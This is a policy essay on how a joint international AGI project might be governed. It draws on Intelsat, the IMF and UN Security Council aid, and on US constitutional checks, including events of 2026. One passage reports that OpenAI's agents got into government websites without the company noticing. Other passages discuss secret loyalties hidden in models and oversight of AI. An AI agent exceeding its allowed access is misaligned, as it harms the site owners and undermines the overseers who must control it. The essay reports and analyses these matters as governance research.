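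Even so, Belfield ranks the partnership above both private and national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resistance to misuse. A national project ranks first on security, and the existing private projects rank first on feasibility. Belfield offers these rankings as a contribution to a debate that is far from settled.

The high rank for resistance to misuse is hard to justify from the decision rules, which give the American president the same authority as in a national project. The rank depends on the allies' ability to object and, if that fails, to leave. This would make a president hesitate while the project still needed their money and chips. But the computers would be in the United States, guarded by its security services, so an ally that left could withhold future contributions but would leave the AI behind. Intelsat for AGI gives allies less influence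 than it seems to, but it does let four of them block the release of a model.

Belfield's partnership would gradually take over other frontier projects without banning them. It would get the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively for a time, then sell or transfer them to licensed organisations when the next generation arrived. Companies could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one, and calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

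Belfield's defence is that rising costs were concentrating the industry anyway. In 2024 only four or five giant companies and their partners could still afford frontier training. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because going from five equal developers to four raises concentration, measured as the sum of squared shares, only from 0.20 to 0.25, while going from four to one raises it to 1. Three leading American companies are still competing closely two years later, so rising costs have not yet produced a single winner.

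### MAGIC's missing board

The 2023 paper *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* goes further than either plan in removing rivals. The consortium it proposes would do all the world's advanced AI development at a single, heavily guarded site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Any country could join, and the United States and China might lead it together. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

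The paper barely describes who would control this site. It specifies no voting shares, no board and no procedure for removing the consortium's leaders. It even suggests that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. A country that joined only the ban would give up its right to build advanced AI without being able to see what the consortium was building.

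Secrecy would make this worse. Researchers would work in separate compartments, could go to prison for revealing classified information, and could not take similar jobs after leaving. These rules make theft harder, but they would also deter an engineer who wanted to warn the member governments about a secret loyalty. *Taking control* (2023), which develops the same plan, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. It also asks the consortium to prevent anyone else from developing advanced AI illegally, so the only organisation with such AI would help to police everyone else.

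The monopoly would cover far more than the largest models. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the limit in Intelsat for AGI and about a twentieth of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Any such limit also has to fall as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²⁵ within three years. A joint project that began by replacing a few very large developers would end up forbidding work that much smaller organisations could afford.

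MAGIC suggests one arrangement that would preserve some rivalry. Instead of a single site, the consortium could run fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Researchers in one laboratory could then check another's models, which would make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model. MAGIC warns that having several laboratories would make security and control more difficult.

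The 2023 paper described its goal as careful stewardship of advanced AI, not an absolute ban. Miotti, who co-wrote that paper, now wants governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). If a ban worked, no board would have a superintelligence to misuse, but governments would still have to give somebody the power to enforce the ban.

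### Leaving members able to stop the project

Under a design called multi-sovereign deterrence, one international body would control most frontier computing, but its members would keep independent means of stopping it. The body could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. A large enough minority of members could shut down the body's computers without its consent, or stop a member that was using AI dangerously. The suggested minimum is about 30 per cent, though it could be higher. As a last resort, countries with suitable weapons could bomb the data centres, which would be far from any city.

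A minority's power to cut off the project's computers is a much stronger check than the founders' right to block decisions in Intelsat for AGI. If four founders vote against releasing a model, it still runs inside the project. Cutting off the computers can also stop a director who ignores the vote.

With nine members, a 30 per cent rule would let any three halt the project. If one member were abusing the AI, and each of the other eight were as likely to act as not, at least three would act 86 per cent of the time. If stopping the project took six of them, they would succeed only 14 per cent of the time.

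A low threshold also makes mistaken shutdowns and blackmail easier. If each of the nine members has a 5 per cent chance each year of wanting to shut the project down for a bad reason, a rule that lets any one of them do so would cause a needless shutdown in 37 per cent of years. Requiring three members to agree reduces this to less than 1 per cent, if they act independently. But three members with a common grievance, such as a trade dispute, could threaten a shutdown to get their way. A threshold of about a third seems a reasonable compromise, but no calculation can show how governments would behave when a shutdown might cost them a large part of their economies.

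The threat of other countries bombing the project's data centres is a much less convincing check. New Zealand could not realistically strike a data centre in Texas, so this threat mainly protects countries that are already powerful, and carrying it out might start a war. It would also stop working if the project built AI that could disarm other militaries.

*Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became capable of dominating the world. Rivals therefore have a reason to attack early, and the essay proposes removing that incentive through a shared programme under multilateral oversight. But it warns that a coalition with such AI would threaten every country outside it, just as a single state would. A joint project of American allies that excluded China and Russia would calm fears within the alliance but might increase them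 elsewhere.

Intelsat for AGI proposes to reassure outsiders with cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Like the promise not to persecute people, the sovereignty promise depends on the members keeping it. Outsiders could not enforce it through the project, because enforcement is a major decision, which the United States can veto.

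### If the race ends in one project anyway

Supporters of a joint project reply that if the race will have a single winner anyway, it is better for six governments to agree on major decisions than for one president or chief executive to make them. Forethought makes this point to the smaller countries, which would have almost no control over AGI if the United States built it alone.

Whether a joint project is safer than a national one depends on how much outside resistance it removes. Suppose outsiders could stop an abusive national project 60 per cent of the time, but an abusive joint project only 20 per cent of the time because so many potential opponents had joined it. Attempted abuses would then succeed 80 per cent of the time in the joint project, compared with 40 per cent in the national one. To be as safe as the national project, the joint one would have to make attempts half as likely.

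Intelsat for AGI easily does this for major decisions, if the treaty includes the count of founders. In the earlier example, that rule reduced the risk from one in eight to one in 110, but it doesn't reduce the risk for ordinary decisions, which the American president still controls. With these numbers, the joint project is much safer than a national project for abuses that need a major decision, but twice as dangerous for abuses that need only ordinary ones.

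If outsiders would be equally helpless against either project, the joint project is never more dangerous in this calculation. The supporters' argument is therefore strongest when the alternative is an American project that is already far ahead. It is weaker when the alternative is several companies of similar strength, because each still faces rivals with comparable AI.

Choosing when to found a joint project is also hard. If governments act while several developers are still close in capability, they may eliminate competition that would have lasted. If they wait until one developer is clearly ahead, there is less competition left to lose, but the leader has less reason to share control. Forethought thinks a joint project becomes more likely if American leaders come to believe an intelligence explosion is possible. By then, they may also believe they can win alone.

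## Would the leading state control a joint project anyway?

Under the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the United States would run the joint project day to day. Forethought presents this as a strength because if other countries influence only a few decisions, the United States is more likely to agree and bureaucracy is less likely to overwhelm the project. But the other members might not control even those decisions, because a strong member also has informal influence. Its citizens can fill the important posts and learn things that other members don't know. It can threaten to leave, or reward governments that vote with it. And if the main offices and the contractor are on its territory, they have to obey its laws. The original Intelsat offers examples of several of these.

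### A satellite network with an American manager

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build a global satellite network with other countries. The US president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreement that founded Intelsat, and COMSAT became its manager. COMSAT also cast the votes of the United States, Intelsat's largest owner.

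Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they also counted long domestic calls, which helped the United States because it includes Hawaii. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a cap on new members' total votes ensured that its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

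The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), the British edition of the treaty, sets out how the governing committee voted. The Europeans together had roughly 30 per cent of the votes at first, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 per cent.

| Decision | What the US needed from others | Could the Europeans block it? |
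|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Members with 8.5 points had to attend | No |
| Fourteen important matters, such as budgets and contracts | 12.5 points in favour | Yes |
| Some of the fourteen, after 60 days without agreement | 8.5 points in favour | No |

The last row shows how carefully the Americans had bargained. They had insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight to Europe, and these three together had exactly the votes the United States needed once the 60 days were over. The Europeans could delay a budget, a launch or the choice of satellites, but they couldn't block any of these alone.

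The 12.5-point rule also protected the other members less as the American share fell. When the United States held 60.1 per cent of the votes, it took members with 69 per cent of the remaining votes to block an important decision. At 50.5 per cent, it would have taken 75 per cent. The AGI plan avoids this problem if its treaty makes decisions depend on the number of founders who agree as well as on their share of the votes.

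COMSAT influenced Intelsat's decisions before anyone voted on them. It recommended which satellites to build and drew up the budgets, and it had ordered the first satellite before Intelsat existed. It also acted for Intelsat in major contracts, including those for tracking stations in Italy and Australia, according to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). The committee set COMSAT's general policies and pay, but it couldn't hire another manager because the treaty named COMSAT to the role.

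Intelsat's contract rules looked neutral, but American firms won almost all the satellite contracts because they were ahead. Intelsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and it spread work among members only when their bids were comparable. In an interview published by COMSAT History, Abbott Washburn, recalling the later negotiations, described the early Intelsat as "very much a creature of the United States".

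### What the unanimous decisions show

The treaty required the committee to try to act unanimously, and Forethought reports that it usually succeeded. This unanimity might mean that the Americans listened to their partners and compromised, but members also had little reason to vote against a proposal that was going to pass anyway.

To judge from unanimous votes whether the United States controls a joint project, one has to know what each government wanted beforehand. Suppose the United States and its partners initially disagree about 40 of 100 proposals. All 100 may pass unanimously if the Americans give way on half of the 40, but also if they give way on none and their partners see no point in protesting.

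Even then the answer can be unclear. In 1968 the committee unanimously approved Canada's plan for a domestic satellite system, although Washington had originally wanted one network for everyone. Washington may have been conceding to a smaller member, or it may have agreed because American officials were by then considering a domestic system of their own.

The partners' unanimity shows that they found Intelsat worth staying in, since any country could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed. Members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the network's inventions. But a country can gain a lot from an organisation it has little control over, and the same may be true of a joint AGI project.

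### Seventeen per cent of the votes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble, usually in return for economic reforms. Loans need a simple majority on its board, where the United States has about 17 per cent of the votes. Yet PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*, a summary of a talk by the political scientist Randall Stone, reports his view that the United States "runs the show". Stone's *Controlling Institutions* develops a theory of this informal influence and applies it to IMF programmes in Mexico, Russia, South Korea, Indonesia and Argentina.

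*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) explains how the United States influences IMF loans. The managing director brings the board a finished loan programme, which members can't amend and almost always approve unanimously, so whoever shapes the programme beforehand has most of the power. Board members don't see the negotiators' instructions or progress reports. But the American board member routinely interviews the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travel, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in several of the biggest negotiations. Having the IMF's headquarters in Washington helps. Confidentiality was meant to protect the negotiations, but it also leaves fewer governments able to compete for influence with the best-informed one.

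In Stone's account, other leading countries tolerate US interference because it keeps the United States committed to the IMF and because they expect it to be only occasional. The staff usually decide for themselves, and the United States steps in when an important ally needs a favour. If it did this too often, other governments would stop trusting the IMF, which would then become less useful to Washington as well.

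To test the theory, Stone examined 96 countries that had IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the loan conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on public debt, and counted how many applied to each country. If the United States protects its friends, countries that get more American aid should face fewer conditions, but mainly when they badly need the money. Stone found this pattern. Among financially vulnerable countries with capable governments, those with one standard deviation more American aid had about a third fewer categories of conditions. Recipients of American aid were also 39 per cent more likely to have a programme approved, while aid from other rich countries made no visible difference.

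The study infers from aid that American officials asked for favours, but it doesn't observe the requests themselves. Countries that receive a lot of aid may also differ from others in ways that the data miss. To explain the result, though, those differences would have to matter only when a country was financially vulnerable, which makes this explanation less convincing.

Companies may also be able to influence a joint project through the leading state. In a separate paper on lobbying in the United States, Stone found that IMF programmes tended to have more conditions, including financial ones, when financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, and fewer when the same firms lobbied more broadly. An AI company working for a joint project would also have a reason to lobby the government with the most influence over the project.

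### Paying for votes at the Security Council

Ten of the 15 members of the UN Security Council serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. Researchers can therefore study influence on the council by comparing the aid a country receives before, during and after its term. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, did this for developing countries, using records of American aid from 1946 to 2001. During a country's term, its aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent on average and its development aid from the UN by 8 per cent.

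The timing suggests that the United States was paying for influence. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the council and fell back almost immediately after it left. It rose more in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote mattered more. The extra aid should have lasted longer if membership merely drew attention to a country's poverty. The increase in UN aid came mainly through UNICEF, the children's agency, which the United States has long influenced heavily.

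The voting rules alone do not explain these payments. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each permanent member 19.6 per cent of the power on the council and each temporary member less than 0.2 per cent. But the United States also wants broad support, because a unanimous resolution makes a war look more legitimate. A small member's vote can therefore be worth more than its share of voting power suggests, and a rich country may still be able to buy it cheaply.

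IMF lending shows a similar pattern. *Global horse trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) studied 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to have IMF programmes. It also found some evidence that their programmes came with fewer conditions. *Foreign aid funnel?* later tested earlier findings about aid by comparing countries' real council terms with invented ones, drawn from plausible alternative histories in which countries served at different times. If the invented terms had often produced effects as large as the real ones, the earlier findings could have been due to chance. The reanalysis largely confirmed those findings.

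None of this shows that members voted as the United States wanted. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) examines how they voted, using 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members that voted with the United States on every decision in a year got about 42 per cent more American aid than countries outside the Security Council, and about 51 per cent more in loans from both the IMF and the World Bank. Members that disagreed even once got no significant increase. For World Bank loans, the difference between these two groups of members could be due to chance.

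These are still correlations, because governments choose how to vote. A country might vote with the United States and receive more aid because relations between the two had already improved. Dreher and colleagues partly address this possibility by comparing countries with similar voting records in the UN General Assembly, but they accept they can't fully rule it out.

Dreher and colleagues also found that the United States seems to reward its friends openly and less friendly countries through international organisations. In 1979, when Bangladesh was on the UN Security Council, American aid to it fell, but IMF loan commitments rose from nothing to $85 million. An American president who paid an unfriendly government directly would face awkward questions at home. If the IMF pays, the president can say that an international board made the decision. Dreher and colleagues call this the "dirty-work"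 hypothesis, and it suggests that an international label does not necessarily make a project harder to abuse.

### The same methods in an AGI project

Suppose a joint AGI project has an American contractor and half its data centres in the United States. The American government could use all these methods, but some would give it more influence than others, and some would be much harder for its partners to notice.

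A threat to leave would be obvious, and its strength would depend on what each side could do alone. Suppose cooperation is worth 100 in total, while the United States could get 50 alone and the other members 10. If the two sides split the remaining 40 equally, the United States gets 70 and the others get 30. Now suppose AI improves until the United States could get 80 alone. Only 10 remains to split, so the United States gets 85 and the others get 15, even though every member has the same voting power as before.

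The other members could increase their share by withholding chipmaking equipment. If this reduced what the United States could get alone from 50 to 30, their share would rise from 30 to 40. Keeping half the data centres abroad also helps them, because the United States would lose half the computers if it withdrew. But most of the contractor's engineers would stay on the American side, and the other members might not know how to use their remaining machines well.

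Side payments would be harder to see, because the project could make them itself. Under the plan in Intelsat for AGI, the United States could use its majority on ordinary decisions, such as who gets computing time, to reward a government that supported it on a major decision. Canadian scientists might get more computing time a month after Canada backed an American proposal, and the project could usually give a plausible technical reason for the change. The United States wouldn't need to spend any money, so Congress would have no aid budget to examine.

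The treaty could make it harder for the United States to buy votes by requiring more founders to agree. Suppose the eight smaller founders would sell their votes for favours worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. If a decision needs five of those votes, the United States can get them for favours worth 15 in total, compared with 36 if it needs all eight. But counting founders gives the most dependent government's agreement the same weight as the most independent one's.

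American law would give the United States another way to control the project, even without soldiers at the data centre. An order like the one that barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its new models in June could shut out other members' engineers overnight. The first Intelsat had little protection against this kind of pressure because its interim agreements gave it no explicit exemption from its members' laws, according to *Comsat and Intelsat Miscellaneous Materials, 1968-1969*. American arms-export rules also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

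A new treaty could give the AGI project legal immunity, but its contractor would still have American managers, shareholders and licences. An open order from the US government would cause a public row, so delay might serve it better. If security officials cleared American engineers in two months and foreign ones in a year, Americans would fill most of the sensitive posts at first, even if no rule reserved them for Americans. They would then train the next recruits and decide who was ready for promotion.

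American influence would be strongest, and hardest to see, in what the contractor told the board. A board voting on whether to release a model would rely on tests that the contractor had designed, run and summarised. American officials who knew the engineers could hear about a dangerous new ability weeks before the other governments did. They could also ask the contractor to delay a proposal, leave out an inconvenient option or describe a military use as routine testing. The other governments could not vote against these requests, because the requests would never come before the board.

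The leading state's control would be a more serious problem in a joint AGI project than it was in Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, because other members would find it harder to see what the project was doing. Intelsat's members had their own ground stations and could tell whether a telephone call went through. A board member in London can't tell as easily what a model in Texas can do, or whether someone is using it to look for weaknesses in another country's computer systems. Giving smaller founders more votes would therefore do little to protect them unless the treaty also gave them independent access to the models and the records of their use.

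### When smaller members got their way

Intelsat itself shows that a leading state can lose control. The Europeans had accepted the 1964 terms partly because they were temporary. The treaty required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference soon afterwards. The interim terms stayed in force until a new agreement replaced them, so delay helped the American negotiators, who hoped to keep those terms for as long as possible. The target date for the new agreements was January 1970, but they took effect only in February 1973.

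Even so, the Americans lost a great deal of control. The new agreements capped their votes at 40 per cent, however much they used the network. The organisation itself took over management, though COMSAT stayed on until 1979 during the transition. The agreements also set out a procedure for countries to start separate systems. Each country had one vote in an assembly of all member states.

The Europeans' bargaining position had improved in the meantime. In 1964 they had refused an American clause that would have committed them to a single commercial system, and France and Germany were now developing their own satellites. Intelsat had also grown from 11 members to 83. The Europeans still needed American rockets, and the Franco-German satellite Symphonie flew on one in 1974. By 1979 Europe had its own rocket, Ariane.

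A joint AGI project would remove much of what helped Intelsat's other members, because banning rival frontier training would give members' engineers less chance to become independent of the American contractor. Everyone in 1964 also expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the American lead in AGI might grow, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence later. A promise to renegotiate would therefore help the other members most if the talks had to take place while the project still needed their chips and money.

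The United States reportedly promised temporary members of the UN Security Council "rich rewards" before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, yet the council did not authorise the war. The decision was public and closely watched, and other powerful countries opposed the invasion. The United States invaded anyway, and the council could not stop it because the army took its orders from Washington. A project board that refused to approve a use of AI would have the same problem unless the computers needed its members' cooperation to run.

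A country can also refuse more easily if the leading state has little to take away from it. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the first Gulf War. Cuba, which was on the UN Security Council at the same time, had no American aid to lose and voted against the United States on the resolutions that mattered to Washington. The Netherlands would be better placed to refuse than either, because the United States needs its chipmaking machines, but New Zealand has no such advantage.

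The IMF is also somewhat reassuring, since Stone found that the United States usually doesn't interfere in it. Restraint works there because members deal with each other year after year and don't want to ruin the organisation over one loan. Members of an AGI project might have no chance to respond after an abuse. If a single use of the AI could put a president permanently in power, it would hardly matter that the United States had followed the rules until then.

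Stone argues that countries delegate a lot of authority only where their long-term interests are similar. They gave the IMF wide discretion over loans, but they limited the World Trade Organization to judging disputes under existing rules. Controlling superintelligence seems more like trade than lending, because its military uses could keep members' interests from aligning for decades. Governments that understand how informal influence works may therefore refuse to join, or insist on inspectors and shutdown powers before joining.

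### Is a dominated joint project still better than a national one?

A joint project dominated by the United States may still spread power more widely than a national project, because the United States would have to buy off or pressure several other governments, which is harder than acting without anyone's agreement. The difference depends on how many founding states could refuse American demands without serious harm to themselves.

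The table uses the earlier example with invented probabilities, in which a major abuse requires the cooperation of the American president and five of the eight smaller founders. In this version, some founders always follow the United States because it has bought or intimidated them.

| Founders that always follow the US | Chance that a major abuse gets enough support |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 110 |
| 2 | 1 in 56 |
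| 3 | 1 in 36 |
| 4 | 1 in 18 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 8 |

A national project also has a risk of one in eight, since only the president has to be willing. The joint project's risk at this stage is less than a quarter of that with three dependent founders, but with five its voting rules no longer add protection.

The comparison is closer if, as in the earlier example, a joint project has fewer opponents outside it and attempted abuses succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 40. The risk of a successful abuse is then about 4.8 per cent for the national project. For the joint project, it is 2.2 per cent with three dependent founders, 4.5 per cent with four and 9.6 per cent with five. A joint project in which most of the smaller founders do what Washington wants could therefore be worse than an openly American one.

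These figures cover only abuses that need a major decision. Informal influence hardly changes ordinary decisions, because the United States controls those already. Even eight independent governments can't vote down an abuse that the contractor hides from the board. Partners in a joint project are still more likely to notice such an abuse than foreigners shut out of a national project, especially if the partners' own experts can inspect the models and the logs.

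International membership could also weaken domestic opposition, because voters would find it harder to tell who was responsible for a decision than they would with a national project. The IMF can lend without the approval of the US Congress, which is one reason presidents have found it convenient. A president could similarly tell Congress that a joint board had approved some use of AI, or that the treaty kept the details secret, when the other governments had merely gone along with an American request.

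A joint project seems better than a national one if at least five of the eight smaller founders can refuse American requests and their experts can see how the AI is being used. The United States would then have at most three dependable followers, so it would have to persuade at least two independent governments to support a major decision. If the smaller founders depend on American favours and learn about the AI only from an American contractor, they would mostly approve what the United States had already decided.

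## Are constitutional checks stronger than international accountability?

The earlier comparison of joint and national projects assumed that a national project becomes dangerous as soon as the president is willing to misuse it, but Congress or a court might stop such a president. In that example, one president in eight would be willing, while a joint project with three founders that always follow the United States would back a major abuse one time in 36. If we ignore resistance from abroad, the national project would be as safe as that joint one only if American institutions stopped about 78 per cent of attempts.

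In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish checks and balances from accountability. Checks and balances work in advance, because an official needs other people's cooperation to act. Accountability works afterwards, when other people find out what the official did and punish it. The fear of punishment can also deter abuse, but nobody could punish an abuse that put a president permanently in power, so checks that work in advance matter most here.

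### What Congress knew about the bomb

Congress's strongest power over a national project is its control of money. The government may spend only what Congress appropriates, so a majority in either chamber can block the project's budget by doing nothing. By contrast, a law restricting the project needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, and removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate. A president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can therefore survive both a veto override attempt and an impeachment trial.

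But members of Congress can't refuse money for something they don't know about. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, asked about a mysterious plant under construction in Washington State. It was going to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Truman by telephone that it belonged to a secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. Stimson briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944 and four senators that June, and they agreed to get the money through without questions. Most of the 531 members of Congress voted for a project that cost about $2 billion without knowing what it was. Truman got a full account only after becoming president in April 1945.

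Congress now has intelligence committees, which the president must normally inform about secret operations. But the president is allowed to limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress.

A national AGI project would be hard to hide because it would take over well-known companies and enormous data centres. The important secrets would be what its newest model could do and who was giving it instructions. Members of Congress might approve the budget every year, visit the buildings and still not know that White House staff were using the model to plan an election campaign.

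Emergency powers weaken Congress further. In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency so that he could build a border wall with money Congress had approved for military construction. Both chambers passed a resolution to end the emergency, Trump vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. A project that sold AI services through its contractors might not need to divert money, because its customers could cover the running costs.

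### Fifty-five days in 1952

The best evidence that a court can stop a president from taking over an industry comes from the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep an imminent strike from shutting them down. The steel companies sued. A federal judge ruled against the government three weeks later, and on 2 June the Supreme Court upheld that ruling 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Although the government had argued that the army couldn't do without the steel, Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers went on strike.

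Justice Robert Jackson argued in a separate opinion, which later courts have often used, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and had decided against it.

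*Youngstown* would therefore be a serious obstacle for a president who seized the AI companies against Congress's wishes, but a much smaller one if the president could point to a law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how the Defense Production Act might serve. Without nationalising any company, the president could use it to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power, which could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project. The paper adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

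The steel case was also easy to bring to court. Truman had announced the seizure, and rich companies had property to defend. If a president misused an AI that the government already owned, the victims might never find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the challengers couldn't show that the government was watching them. Even when victims have evidence, the government can ask the judge to exclude it as a state secret. And if obedient AI did most of the government's work, a president could ignore a ruling with the help of far fewer officials.

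### Inspectors, journalists, states and voters

Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from the inside but are supposed to be independent of the agencies' heads. They could discover a misuse of AI that no outsider knew about. However, the defence secretary can lawfully stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters, though Congress must receive an explanation. A president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge ruled eight months later that this was illegal but did not reinstate them.

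Project staff could also take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who passes it to Congress through the director of national intelligence. The law allows three weeks for this, but in 2019 a complaint about Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine took more than six weeks because the acting director held it back at first.

Journalists can publish what officials hide. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that newspapers could go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, only 17 days after the first story appeared. But the courts have been more cautious about weapons. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and the ban lasted about six months. During the Manhattan Project the government asked editors not to mention atomic research, and almost all of them complied without the government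 going to court. If Congress passed a secrecy law for AI like the one for nuclear weapons, it would be meant to hide how the models work, but it could also hide who was using them.

The 50 states are a slower check, but they are harder to remove because a president can't dismiss a governor. They can refuse permits for power stations and sue the federal government. They also run elections, so a president can't simply cancel one. But the states have little direct power over a federal project. In 1943 an army officer handed the governor of Tennessee a proclamation that put the Manhattan Project's Tennessee site under military control. The governor tore it up, and the project carried on.

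Elections are the only one of these checks that lets ordinary citizens replace the people in charge. Their weakness is that they happen on a fixed schedule. The Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026, but the president's term lasts until January 2029.

During an intelligence explosion, all these checks would be even slower relative to the technology. The table uses the earlier example of AI making research ten times as fast.

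| Event | Time it took | Ordinary AI progress in that time, at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court lets newspapers print the Pentagon Papers (1971) | 17 days | 6 months |
| Whistleblower's complaint reaches Congress (2019) | 44 days | 14 months |
| Supreme Court ends the steel seizure (1952) | 55 days | 18 months |
| House leaders learn of the bomb project after the army's General Groves takes charge (1942–44) | 17 months | 14 years |
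| Longest wait for a congressional election | 2 years | 20 years |

A fast-moving project weakens a check much less when the check applies in advance. If the project must wait for Congress to vote before it releases or uses a model, a slow Congress delays the project instead of falling behind it. American law has few such rules for secret programmes once they are funded.

### What happened to these checks in 2026

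On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories included Elon Musk, OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of each company's board read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

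Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported. A constitution is useful against abuse because somebody other than the ruler can enforce it. The accord, however, is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty. The president and the companies settled the country's AI policy for the time being without a vote in Congress, though the text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

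Events in the weeks before the signing gave reason to doubt internal controls. OpenAI's agents had gotten into websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator without the company noticing. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions, according to Görgen. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect such intrusions by a secret government project's agents.

In November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing AGI and using AI to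 improve AI. The suit is at an early stage and may fail on a technicality, because private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property.

Still, four small organisations could take some of the world's most valuable companies to court and force them to answer in public. They couldn't do the same to a national project, including one created by nationalising those companies, because a state can't regulate the federal government without its consent.

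The disputes between the government and the companies never tested most of the government's powers. Anthropic disagreed with the order that took its Fable 5 model off the market in June but obeyed it. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, whereas the first court ruling in the steel case took 21 days. Leicht thinks developers give way partly because they fear what the administration would do if they resisted, and partly because they are worried about their own models. If a company agrees to an informal request, a court has no order to review.

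An executive order issued in June made this kind of cooperation more regular. Under a formally voluntary system, the National Security Agency helps decide which models count as dangerous, and the government sees new models before the public does. The administration kept the details confidential, and in September a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Leicht warns that classification reinforces itself, because only people with a security clearance can challenge the intelligence agencies' claim that they alone have the necessary expertise.

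A private company can refuse the government, as Anthropic did when it kept the protections on its technology despite pressure, according to The National (2026). Under a national project, the president could replace a manager who refused. Congress had passed no law regulating AI by November, although the new majority may pass one.

### Whom does an international body answer to?

According to Grant and Keohane, people need three things to hold someone accountable: standards to judge by, information about what happened and a way to impose sanctions. They also describe two models of who is entitled to do this. In the delegation model, it is those who gave the organisation its power, and in the participation model, it is those the organisation affects. The World Bank's officials can therefore be right when they say that they answer to the governments that set it up, and its critics can also be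 right when they say that it doesn't answer to the poor people whose lives its projects change.

Grant and Keohane think international organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or undemocratic states, because governments supervise them closely and fund them. But in a 2003 comparison they cite, One World Trust scored five international organisations, six companies and seven campaign groups and found no significant difference between the three types, though the sample of 18 was small.

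Their conclusion is based on organisations that depend on their members for money and have no army. A joint AGI project could become very different from these. The table applies Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms to a joint project that has no rivals, earns its own income and runs superhuman AI. The last column applies them to an American national project in the same position.

| Mechanism | How it works | Joint project | National project |
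|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers dismiss or demote staff | Works, but not against the managers | Works, but not against the president |
| Supervisory | Governments restrain or replace the organisation's leaders | Works if the board learns the facts | Works if Congress learns the facts |
| Fiscal | Funders withhold money | Mostly lost | Weaker, but Congress can still restrict spending |
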